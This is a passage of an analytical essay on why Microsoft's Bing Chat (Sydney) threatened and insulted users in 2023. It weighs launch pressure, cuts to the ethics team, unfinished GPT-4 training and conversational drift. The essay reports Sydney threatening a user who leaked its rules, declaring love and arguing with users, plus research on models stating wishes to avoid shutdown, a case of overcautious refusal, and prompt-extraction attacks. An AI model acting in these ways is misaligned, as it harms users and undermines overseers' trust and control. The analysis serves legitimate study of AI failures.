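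If Microsoft hurried late in the project, ChatGPT is a likelier cause than Google's Bard. The New York Times dates the "frantic tone" of the competition to ChatGPT's release. Google and Microsoft announced Bard and Bing Chat a day apart, but Microsoft had been working on Bing Chat for months, and the news agency AP described Google as the company that was catching up. Microsoft has not published the launch date it planned before ChatGPT appeared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company brought it forward.

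The race affected Google's safety review more visibly than Microsoft's. In March 2023, two Google employees who assessed the risks of new products recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to release an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to the assessment. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March. If the reviewers' side is right, this is a clear case of staff being overruled under pressure to launch, which Microsoft's own launch had helped to create.

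### What Microsoft stood to gain

In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held on the day of the launch, executives told investors that advertisers had spent more than half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40 per cent of it on search. Each percentage point of the search market was therefore worth about $2 billion in revenue to Microsoft. The company's whole advertising business, including LinkedIn, had brought in nearly $18 billion over the previous year.

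Microsoft also gained from having a small share of the search market. An analyst on the call noted that OpenAI had talked of a couple of cents per query, and Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Microsoft's search business, accepted that chat cost more to provide than ordinary search. If a chat answer costs two cents more, Bing can cover it with advertising revenue from new users. Google would have to pay the extra two cents for existing users, who might see no more advertisements than before. Nadella told Patel that for Microsoft "every day is incremental gross margin", while its competitor had to protect "every user and all the gross margin".

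Microsoft also risked less by making mistakes, because search was a small part of its business, while most of Google's income depended on it. Microsoft would therefore have had a reason to release an imperfect chatbot sooner than Google even if no rival had been about to launch one.

The revenue figures alone give little reason to hurry. Even if Microsoft had gained a full point of the market as soon as it launched, a two-month delay would have cost it about $330 million, less than 2 per cent of a year's advertising revenue. Ockenden expected the growth to be gradual. Delay would have been very expensive only if the first company to offer chat in a search engine could keep its new users after others caught up.

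In March 2023 Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email, seen by the New York Times, that the first company to introduce a product in such a period "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He added that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks.

Bing's experience does not support him. Microsoft launched six weeks before Google, and a month later it reported 100 million daily users, a third of them new. But in June the Wall Street Journal found that Bing was still far behind ChatGPT. That autumn, Nadella complained in testimony at Google's antitrust trial about how hard Google's search engine was to avoid (Oreskovic, 2023, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*). He later put his challenge to Google down to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). But Microsoft knew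 none of this in February, and belief in a first-mover advantage can create just as much pressure to launch even if it is mistaken.

### What the executives said and wrote

Microsoft had been worried about Google's AI since at least 2019. In June of that year Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that is now a heavily redacted court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI programs of Google and OpenAI while they were competing at games, but he became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train language models with Google's. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, even though it already had the design. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple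 years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). The exchange is good evidence that fear of Google helped bring Microsoft and OpenAI together, but it has little bearing on how Microsoft tested a chatbot three and a half years later.

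Nadella made his best-known remark in his interview with Patel on the day of the launch. He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search, hoped it would come out and show that it could dance, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He plainly enjoyed the contest, but a chief executive might say the same about a product his staff had tested for years. His answer was more informative when Patel asked what had made him decide the product was ready to announce. Nadella described the Rumi translation and the business opportunity. He had talked about safety earlier in the interview, but he did not mention a test that Bing Chat had to pass before the launch.

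Schillace was blunter in his email, calling it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". He wrote this in March, after Bing Chat had launched and Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. The email therefore shows what one executive thought soon after the launch, and cannot be an instruction that the Bing team followed, although critics often cite it as though it explained the release. His advice is sensible for some faults, such as a badly placed button, which a developer can correct a week later with little harm to anyone. But a later fix does not help a person whom the chatbot has already threatened or defamed.

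### The cuts to the ethics team

The most direct evidence of pressure from the top is a recording made before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft had a team called Ethics and Society, which helped product designers apply the company's principles on responsible AI. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer, which reported the story in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, obtained audio of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the change.

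Montgomery told the team that the pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and move them "into customers hands at a very high speed". He gave this as the reason for moving people out of the team. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied, adding that the pressures remained the same.

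This evidence meets more of the definition of launch pressure than anything else on the public record. A senior manager named the two people applying the pressure, connected it to a cut in staff who looked for risks, and rejected an objection. He was speaking privately to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. This was in October 2022, before ChatGPT or Bard had appeared, so Nadella and Scott already wanted speed before either product gave them a new reason for it. Montgomery did not mention Google in the remarks that Platformer published, although Nadella's interest in the model had centred on search from the start.

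Montgomery said that the team was "evolving" and its work would move into the groups that built the products. That can work well, since an ethicist who works beside the engineers may hear about a fault earlier than one in a central office. According to the New York Times, the team's remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing staff, and Montgomery told them in December that their work was still vital. But they told Platformer that there were now too few of them to carry out their plans.

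On 6 March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. This was a month after the launch, so it can't have contributed to Bing Chat's behaviour in February, though Fortune (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the dismissals as the removal of "bothersome friction". Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules, and the head of that office, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

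It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught the hostility, since none of the concerns that have become public predicted that Bing Chat would threaten people. In 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in internal documents that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some staff argued that a program that stated falsehoods did not belong in a search engine. After the launch, the ethics team wrote that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its errors or take it for a human. These fears were reasonable, and the last came close to what happened in some conversations.

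In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, the team warned that a short prompt with an artist's name could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both accounts may be true, since the company could have made other changes.

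Five current and former employees also told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI guidelines. Three people said that ethics experts who worked on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had trained it on. Crampton disagreed and said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the data.

There is strong evidence that Microsoft's leaders wanted speed and reorganised staff to get it, and some evidence that managers overruled people who urged caution. It is plausible to infer that Bing Chat itself was tested less as a result, but nobody has published evidence that Microsoft shortened its schedule or cancelled any of its tests.

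### OpenAI as a second rival

Public talk of a race with Google drew attention away from Microsoft's awkward position with its partner, OpenAI. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT in public, just as Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Microsoft executives were anxious about the launch, according to the same report. Some people at Microsoft feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*.

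The Information reported that in December 2022 Nadella said OpenAI's 250 people were outdoing Microsoft's 1,500 AI researchers and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* repeats the remark and adds that OpenAI had approached other search engines about licensing its technology. Microsoft had bought a large share in OpenAI but did not control which companies it supplied.

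In December and January, OpenAI gave Microsoft a more immediate reason to hurry than Google did. ChatGPT was already available, and every week more people were getting used to asking it questions they might have typed into Bing. Google had the users and advertising revenue that Microsoft wanted, but it did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, after Microsoft's launch.

But ChatGPT's success also benefited Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. In the race model's terms, enmity was lower between Microsoft and OpenAI than between Microsoft and Google, which should have made caution easier. OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down, and some people inside Microsoft wanted to wait and learn from how customers used ChatGPT. Competition with OpenAI thus gave Microsoft both a reason to launch soon and an easy way to learn while it waited. The lessons would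 have been incomplete, because ChatGPT ran on an older model than Bing Chat and had no search engine attached.

### Release as a form of testing

Microsoft's defence is that it prepared carefully, released the chatbot to a limited group and learned things it could not have learned in private. It did prepare for the launch, which came at least five months after Nadella first saw the model. Nadella told Patel that engineers had worked on the system prompt, tied the model's answers to search results and built filters to catch harmful content. Crampton said that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

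Waiting also does not guarantee that a chatbot will be safe, and a company that waits to find every fault will never release one. Google kept Meena private for years, and two Google reviewers still thought Bard was not ready in March 2023.

Some faults really do appear only in public, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in N conversations is:

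P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A laboratory test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, whereas a public trial of a million conversations will almost certainly reveal it. For faults this rare, Scott was right that developers could not expect to find them in the lab.

By the same arithmetic, a small trial is better for finding a more common fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a trial of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of exposing it and will produce about three bad experiences. A million conversations would expose the same fault but produce about a thousand bad experiences. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which Microsoft's simulated attacks did not. That mismatch supports the company's argument for using members of the public, but a few thousand would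 have been enough to begin with.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how often Bing Chat gave hostile replies. It did so often enough for testers to publish several examples within ten days, and perhaps for users in a small Indian trial to encounter such replies earlier. The complaints from India also expose a gap in the defence that a company learns from public use, since it learns only if somebody reads what users report.

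A waiting list was the main limit on the preview. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors on the first day that Microsoft would extend it "to millions over the coming weeks". She thought a company with a small market share was free to keep experimenting and to "learn with our users". Within a month about a million people had tried it. Mehdi told NPR that the company had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of cases where things went wrong.

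A company that expects unknown faults has good reason to start with tight limits and relax them as it learns. Microsoft did this with the number of users but not with the length of conversations. A limit of five or ten turns on 7 February would have allowed the same public test at less risk, and by Microsoft's figures most users would hardly have noticed it. The limit would also have made Bing Chat look less impressive beside ChatGPT in the week that Google announced Bard. That may be why Microsoft launched without one, but the company has never explained the choice.

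## The new model and its training as a cause of the behaviour

Pressure to launch can explain why Microsoft released a faulty chatbot, but not why the chatbot made threats and declared its love. A rushed search assistant might just as easily have been slow or dull. To explain the particular behaviour, people looked to the technology, which was new in several ways.

Bing Chat ran on a stronger language model than the public had used before, and the model's training was probably unfinished by OpenAI's own standards. Microsoft had connected it to a live search engine, so its replies could draw on pages written that morning. Many of its users had just discovered chatbots and enjoyed testing them. Each of these new conditions calls for different precautions. Although a developer can't make the public less curious, it can finish the training or leave out the search engine for a while.

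### From separate bots to Prometheus

Sydney existed before the model that made it famous. Warren, in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, traces it to basic bots that Microsoft began testing in Bing in 2017. Individual websites had their own bots, which used machine reading comprehension, a technique for finding answers in a passage of text. By 2021 Microsoft was moving towards a single bot, Sydney, that would answer general questions. Some users in India and China came across it in the first half of that year, with a notice that it was experimental, and in late 2021 others noticed that it called itself Sydney.

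Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, described what followed as "gradual iterations". He wrote on Twitter that the first version used Turing-Megatron, a large language model built by Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the February 2023 version used the best model OpenAI had produced. He was probably simplifying, because Microsoft and Nvidia announced their model in October 2021, about a year after the first tests in India. The earliest users may well have talked to a weaker model.

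"Gradual" describes the interface, which changed little, better than it describes the model. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, calls it "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft combined the new model with Bing in a system called Prometheus. When a user sends a message, the Bing Orchestrator generates a series of search queries. The system passes the results to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. This process, which Microsoft calls grounding, is meant to keep answers accurate and up to date.

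Outsiders found it hard to tell what Prometheus was. Ribas called it an AI model, while Microsoft's launch announcement used the name for a "collection of capabilities and techniques". Parakhin said Prometheus had to understand the internal syntax of Bing's search system and that it passed work to a cheaper model where possible. Microsoft had evidently done a good deal of work on OpenAI's model before the public used it, but has never fully described that work.

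Unnamed sources familiar with the project told Warren that early versions of Sydney had "far less personality until late last year", meaning late 2022. That was around the time OpenAI's model arrived and the first complaints came from India. If the sources are right, the temper that users met in February did not come from the old Sydney. But the new model may have arrived together with new fine-tuning and a new system prompt, and we can't tell from the remark which of them produced the personality. The sources were also speaking after the scandal over that personality, which may have made the contrast with earlier versions seem sharper than it had at the time.

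The same article reports that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February and brought the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Google's Bard. This is anonymous but direct evidence of a shortened schedule. Two weeks would hardly have been enough to retrain the model, but Microsoft could have used them to hold some long conversations with it and add a few instructions.

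### The hypothesis that Microsoft skipped RLHF

In February 2023, soon after the first hostile conversations appeared, Gwern offered the most detailed technical explanation of why Bing Chat behaved so differently from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had supplied the model for both. He argued that Bing Chat ran an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on example dialogues without the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that ChatGPT had received.

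Fine-tuning on dialogues makes a model more likely to write replies like those in the examples, which works well while a conversation resembles them. In RLHF, the model writes its own replies, and training makes it less likely to repeat the kinds that score badly, such as sulky ones. A model that has only imitated good dialogues hasn't had its own bad replies corrected in this way. When a user takes the conversation somewhere the examples didn't cover, the model relies on what it learned from the internet, where quarrels tend to get worse.

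Gwern thought Bing Chat's mistakes accumulated, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. Engineers know a similar problem from machines that learn to drive by copying people. Careful drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so a machine that copies them doesn't learn how to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the road. A small error puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one.

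Gwern had several reasons to suspect that Microsoft had not trained Bing Chat with RLHF. Bing Chat repeated itself in a way that was typical of models without it. In its speech to Kevin Roose about its shadow self, it began five sentences in a row with "I'm tired of being" and the next five with "I want to be". Human raters usually dislike such patterns, so RLHF tends to remove them. Microsoft also had little time for RLHF, which needs many human ratings and is notoriously unstable. OpenAI and others had worked on such methods for more than six years, while Microsoft had had the model for about six months. Gwern doubted that OpenAI would have handed over the expensive ratings it had collected.

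Gwern also noticed that Sarah Bird, who led the responsible-AI engineering, did not mention RLHF in her fairly long account of the safety work at the launch, though she did mention improving the model with OpenAI "through fine-tuning". On 1 March, Parakhin explained that the new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which Gwern read as a sign that RLHF had only just been introduced. Neither point is strong alone, because a speaker at a product launch may leave out a technical term, and Parakhin's phrase would also fit a change from one kind of RLHF to another.

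Microsoft confirmed part of the hypothesis in mid-March 2023, when it acknowledged that Bing had been using GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). When OpenAI's advice to go slower became public in June, Gwern took it as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The Wall Street Journal's report doesn't establish this, because it mentions only "more training", which could mean a first round of RLHF, additional rounds or some other kind of work.

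The timing makes RLHF the most natural explanation. GPT-4 completed its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent about six months refining its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the company began recruiting outside experts to attack the model that August and tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before releasing it. Bing Chat reached the public five weeks before OpenAI's own version, so it had probably missed much of that refinement.

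OpenAI compares an early GPT-4, fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the version it launched. Testers who deliberately probed the early model could get "harassing, demeaning, and hateful content" from it. On a standard set of prompts designed to elicit abusive text, the launched GPT-4 produced such text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. These results don't include the early GPT-4, so they give no figure for a model like the one Microsoft had.

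Another result helps explain how Microsoft could have overlooked the missing stage. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, which changed the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. Anyone who judged an early version by its translations of poetry or its answers to hard questions would have seen nearly all of its ability but learned little about how it might treat users.

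Some of OpenAI's examples complicate the hypothesis. In one, an early GPT-4 answers a request for help with a bomb by listing steps to consider. In another, an early GPT-4 refuses to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes and adds a warning about smoking. The second reply is overcautious, which suggests that OpenAI had already trained at least some early versions to refuse requests. Neither company has published which version Microsoft received. That version may have had some RLHF, and Microsoft's own fine-tuning may then have undone part of it, a possibility Gwern himself raised.

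The lack of RLHF could have made Bing Chat's hostility far more common, but RLHF would not have guaranteed a polite chatbot. OpenAI warns that its models can remain "brittle" after such training and sometimes behave badly in response to harmless requests. Copilot wrote cruel replies about emojis in February 2024, almost a year after Parakhin had spoken of RLHF models in Bing.

OpenAI made GPT-4 available in ChatGPT in March 2023, and no similar wave of threats followed. Although the comparison is rough, it counts strongly against the idea that a more powerful model was bound to behave like Sydney. It can't show how much of the difference was due to RLHF, because ChatGPT also had different instructions and, at that time, no link to a search engine.

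### Other sources of Sydney's character

Sydney may have had a lively character because Microsoft wanted one. The leaked system prompt called for entertaining and engaging replies, and *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints its rules in full. One rule required Sydney's reasoning to be "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible", though the model was sometimes wrong about the year. Another required it to suggest a short message for the user to send next. This explains the ready-made apology in the Avatar exchange, where the model had to suggest a message in the middle of a quarrel and wrote an apology for the user to send.

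Parakhin later said that his team could make Bing "very interesting and creative" or keep it close to its sources, but found it very hard to do both. Microsoft seems to have launched a more creative version than it would have chosen two weeks later. This could explain the emojis and the emotional tone, but wanting an entertaining assistant does not explain why Bing threatened people.

The rules were also written defensively, with wording that made them "confidential and permanent" and provisions for users who would try "to manipulate Sydney". A story about a character who has secrets and expects trickery might well continue with that character treating a nosy stranger as an enemy. This fits the threats to Marvin von Hagen, who had published the rules, but it hardly fits the case of a user who wanted cinema times.

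Microsoft had told The Verge that the leaked rules were genuine, but Parakhin suggested that the leaked text was not the true prompt, because the true one would include sample exchanges. Gwern concluded that Bing Chat had made up part of the text. Microsoft and Parakhin could both be right if users extracted real rules but missed the samples. The samples may then have shaped Sydney's manner more than the rules did, since a model can copy the tone of an example directly.

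McGregor argues that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of speech on the internet can explain every reply in Roose's transcript. That explanation is too broad, because almost any reply resembles something on the internet. His reading of individual replies is more useful. When Roose guessed near the start that the chatbot's code name was Sydney, Bing Chat answered, "How did you know that?" A hidden rule prohibited it from disclosing the name, but in most conversations people react with surprise when someone guesses their secret.

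McGregor got ChatGPT to make the same kind of mistake. He told it never to reply with the words "two bits" and then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the opening of a well-known musical joke. ChatGPT completed the joke with the forbidden words and apologised. An instruction in a prompt makes some replies less likely, but a familiar enough pattern can outweigh it, even in a model trained with RLHF.

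Microsoft may also have trained the model on old chatbot conversations. Gwern suspected this because the company had years of them, including conversations with the affectionate XiaoIce. A model that learned from them might use many emojis, try to keep people talking and declare its love when a user was warm towards it. This would explain the romance in Roose's conversation better than the secrecy rules do. But nobody has shown that Microsoft used this data, and the model could have learned to write love scenes from ordinary fiction.

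These explanations are compatible. Outsiders can partly test them by giving the leaked rules to other models, as Milička and Bednářová did with their fables. Measuring how much the prompt contributed in 2023 would require running Microsoft's original model with and without it, which only Microsoft and perhaps OpenAI could do.

### What Microsoft's safety work looked for

Microsoft did substantial safety work before the launch. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023, last updated in April) dates the start of this work to late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the model without any safeguards, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. A team of experts from several fields then ran many rounds of the same kind of test on Bing's new features. Bird said she had been one of the first people to use the model.

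Because people can read only so many conversations, Microsoft automated part of the measurement. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a simulated user followed the templates in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results using guidelines written for human linguists. The team revised these guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. The team used the proportion of harmful conversations as a score and could repeat the test whenever it changed the product. Since the account describes an "updated" version of this system, some of what it describes may date from after the launch.

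Microsoft's safety work focused mainly on what users might get the chatbot to produce. Microsoft says it measured jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's rules), harmful content, and statements that the search results did not support. Its examples of problematic content include self-harm, violence, hateful speech, inaccurate information and illegal activity, but not a chatbot becoming hostile to its user.

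Parakhin wrote that Microsoft had set the system up to break itself by simulating users, but that it was "not as creative as users" and "very nice by default". A simulated user that stays pleasant while asking for something forbidden may never spend ten turns contradicting the chatbot or ask about its feelings.

During RLHF, OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to score each reply against a written rubric, and the score became part of the reward that trained the model. Microsoft's published account describes using classifiers to measure and block harmful replies, but does not mention using their scores to train the model. That difference would explain why testers saw threats appear on the screen and then vanish, since the filter could remove a threat without making the model less likely to write another.

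### Why long conversations went wrong

For each reply, Bing Chat's language model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation history, the system prompt and the top search results. It had no separate record of what mood it was supposed to convey or whether the conversation was going well, so if the history contained a quarrel, the model had to continue it.

A user might say that the chatbot is wrong and get a slightly sharp reply. That reply becomes part of the text for the next turn, which makes another sharp answer more likely. If the user objects to the tone, that adds another hostile line. After a few exchanges, the text includes a page of argument as well as the polite instructions at the top. Parakhin said that if "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". He added that the model sometimes mixed up who had said what. After several rude messages from a user,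 it could start predicting the user's next insult instead of answering.

Simple arithmetic shows why length matters even before any escalation. Suppose, purely as an invented illustration, that a calm conversation has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile at each turn. The formula for a tester's chance of seeing a rare fault also gives the chance that the conversation has turned hostile by turn n:

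P(hostile by turn n) = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the fault has appeared is then about 5 per cent by turn 5, 14 per cent by turn 15 and 40 per cent by turn 50. A reporter who talks for two hours would therefore have a good chance of seeing a fault that testers would rarely see in short conversations.

The calculation covers only the first hostile reply. If each hostile reply had no effect on the next, most outbursts would last a single turn. But the model conditions on the earlier conversation, so one hostile reply makes another more likely. If the chance of another is 80 per cent, again an invented number, the average outburst lasts five turns, because the chance of stopping at each turn is one in five.

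If the risk at each turn stays at 1 per cent, ten conversations of five turns carry the same chance of at least one hostile reply as one conversation of fifty turns, about 40 per cent. A turn limit still helps by ending an outburst and making the model start a new conversation, but it would prevent more first outbursts only if the risk rises as a conversation goes on. Microsoft thought that it did, and named the problem "conversational drift". Parakhin admitted that the team had discovered it only recently, since most people used the chat for one to three turns.

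Later research has measured such drift inside language models. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to be malicious or to be helpful. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity as a long list of numbers for each word, then subtracted the average for one set of replies from the average for the other. The difference is a direction that represents the trait. In two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the position of the model's activity along this direction just before a reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

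They also found that fine-tuning could move a model along these directions by accident. Training on data that contained nothing malicious, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, sometimes made a model more malicious as well as less accurate. This somewhat supports the idea that Microsoft's fine-tuning data could have shaped Sydney's temper without anyone intending it.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Bing Chat's problem. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. They then tracked this resemblance through long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with programming, but tended to move away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI philosophically.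 Triggers included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on itself. When the researchers kept the models' internal activity near the assistant's normal range, harmful replies to a set of persona-based attacks fell by roughly half, with little loss of ability.

Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing Chat contained both of those triggers, which suggests they may have contributed to its behaviour. But the studies tested different models that had been fully trained as assistants, so their figures can't be applied to Bing Chat. If anything, a model with less of that training might have kept to the assistant's role less reliably even without those triggers.

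### How search fed Sydney's reputation back to it

Bing Chat threatened von Hagen in what was probably its first message of the session, so conversation length does not explain every case. In his case, the search engine supplied the hostile material by adding his posts about the rules to the text the model was continuing.

When someone asked about Sydney after the first news stories, the Orchestrator could search for the name and return articles that quoted the chatbot's threats and described it as unstable. The model would then write a reply for the character in those articles. If the user published that reply, a search engine could index it within hours and return it when the next person asked. Gwern thought this gave Sydney a kind of memory outside the program.

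According to Gwern, Bing Chat was already retrieving comments about his hypothesis by 16 February, and he warned people not to treat its later replies as clean evidence of how Microsoft had trained it. The warning also applies to historians, because a hostile reply from late February may reflect the model's training, the press coverage or both.

Search, which ChatGPT lacked at the time, made the trouble worse but cannot have started it. The Indian complaints of November 2022 came before there was any coverage to retrieve, and there was no reason for a query about cinema times to bring up articles about Sydney. Microsoft planned to quadruple the amount of search text it sent to the model to make answers more accurate. This would probably help with a question about a film, but for a question about Sydney it could also mean four times as much text about Sydney's misbehaviour.

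### Whether newness excuses the failure

Satya Nadella later repeated Microsoft's argument for learning from public use. He told Wired that the company had built a "safety harness" before releasing Sydney, but that "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation", according to an Ars Technica article that the Hong Kong security agency HKCERT reposted. Ribas wrote that Microsoft had learned more from real users in two weeks than in several months in the lab.

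Both may be right about how much they learned, but something new can still be foreseeable. Although nobody had tested this exact model on a million people, researchers had already published evidence about how similar models behave.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. They also ran longer dialogues and found that offensive replies early in a conversation made later ones more likely. A year before Bing Chat's launch, the paper had described the central mechanism behind its failures in long conversations. Microsoft's own simulator used a similar method, so the company could have looked for the same effect, but it would have needed to run the simulated conversations for fifty turns and count insults to the user as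 faults.

Self-protective statements also had a precedent. In December 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a large set of questions about models' stated wishes. Before any RLHF, the two largest models chose the answer that favoured their own survival about 60 per cent of the time, while smaller ones were close to the 50 per cent expected from chance. RLHF increased the stated wish to avoid being shut down. The study gave a reason to expect such statements from a larger model, but it also weakens the view that RLHF would reliably have removed them, because RLHF strengthens whatever the raters and the scoring program reward, and that need not include indifference to being shut down.

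The same study did not fully predict Sydney's behaviour. It found that large models tend to agree with a user's opinions, whereas Bing Chat argued with a user about what year it was. It also appeared only two months before the launch, when Microsoft had little room to change its plans.

The tricks that exposed the system prompt predated Bing Chat's launch. Willison had named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, and people had been using it in public against programs built on GPT-3. Microsoft should have expected someone to extract the system prompt within days, and could have planned for the chatbot to then find the leaked prompt in its search results.

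The model's novelty excuses some parts of the failure better than others. Microsoft had already dealt with a curious public when it released Tay, and it had watched millions of people try to break ChatGPT that winter. OpenAI had pointed out that the training was unfinished. The feedback from news coverage was harder to test in advance because the coverage did not exist yet, though a tester could have added a few fake articles about Sydney to the search results. Probably no one in 2022 could have predicted that the model would settle into one recognisable character and that this character would declare love for a columnist.

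## How much each explanation accounts for

The newness of the model and its unfinished training mostly explain why Bing Chat insulted people, threatened them and declared its love. Competition with Google and OpenAI can't make a language model write threats, but it mostly explains why Microsoft released the program to the public, when many companies keep strange new programs in their laboratories.

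The race and the training were connected because further training took time, and a delay risked losing ground to competitors. OpenAI faced the same choice with the same model and waited longer. It wrote that it was worried about racing "leading to a decline in safety standards", and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4. It also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect such a race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race down. OpenAI launched in March 2023 anyway. By then Bing users had been talking to an early version of the model for five weeks, which probably made OpenAI's caution less effective.

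It is tempting to ask what percentage of the failure each explanation accounts for, but the question has no good answer when a failure needs two conditions at once:

P(public meets a hostile chatbot) = P(model is hostile) × P(company releases it, if it is hostile)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hostility is 80 per cent and the chance of release is 90 per cent, which makes the risk 72 per cent. If better training cuts the chance of hostility to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 9 per cent. If instead the race disappears and the chance of release falls to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 40 per cent. Better training would then remove about 88 per cent of the original risk and ending the race about 44 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the race or with finished training, and other chatbot launches provide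 some evidence.

### Six launches compared

| Launch | Competitive pressure | State of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | None on record | An older design, probably with no large language model | Slurs and Holocaust denial within a day |
| Sydney in India, November 2022 | Executives wanted speed, but ChatGPT was not yet out | Probably an early GPT-4 for some users | Insults and false accusations |
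| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No popular rival | RLHF, on a weaker model | Invented facts, but no wave of threats |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | High | An early GPT-4, probably without much of OpenAI's refinement | Insults, threats, declarations of love |
| Bard, March 2023 | High | Google's own model, with training still under way | False and sometimes dangerous advice in staff tests, but no known wave of threats |
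| GPT-4 in ChatGPT, March 2023 | High | About six months of refinement | Factual errors, but no wave of threats |

Tay is the clearest evidence that Microsoft could release an abusive chatbot without competitive pressure. Peter Lee attributed the launch to XiaoIce's success and the company's curiosity about how a similar chatbot would do in another culture, and no competitor was about to release one first. Tay's technology was too different from Bing Chat's to show anything about RLHF.

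The rush after ChatGPT's release can't have created Sydney's hostility, because Deepa Gupta's complaint from the Indian test came a week before ChatGPT appeared. Launch pressure may still have contributed, since a month earlier John Montgomery had told Microsoft's ethics team that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands very quickly. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes another person on the support thread, who reported using the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January. After listing this user's failings, it said, "You are human, and I am bot". If those dates are right, Sydney was still hostile to users about a month before the launch.

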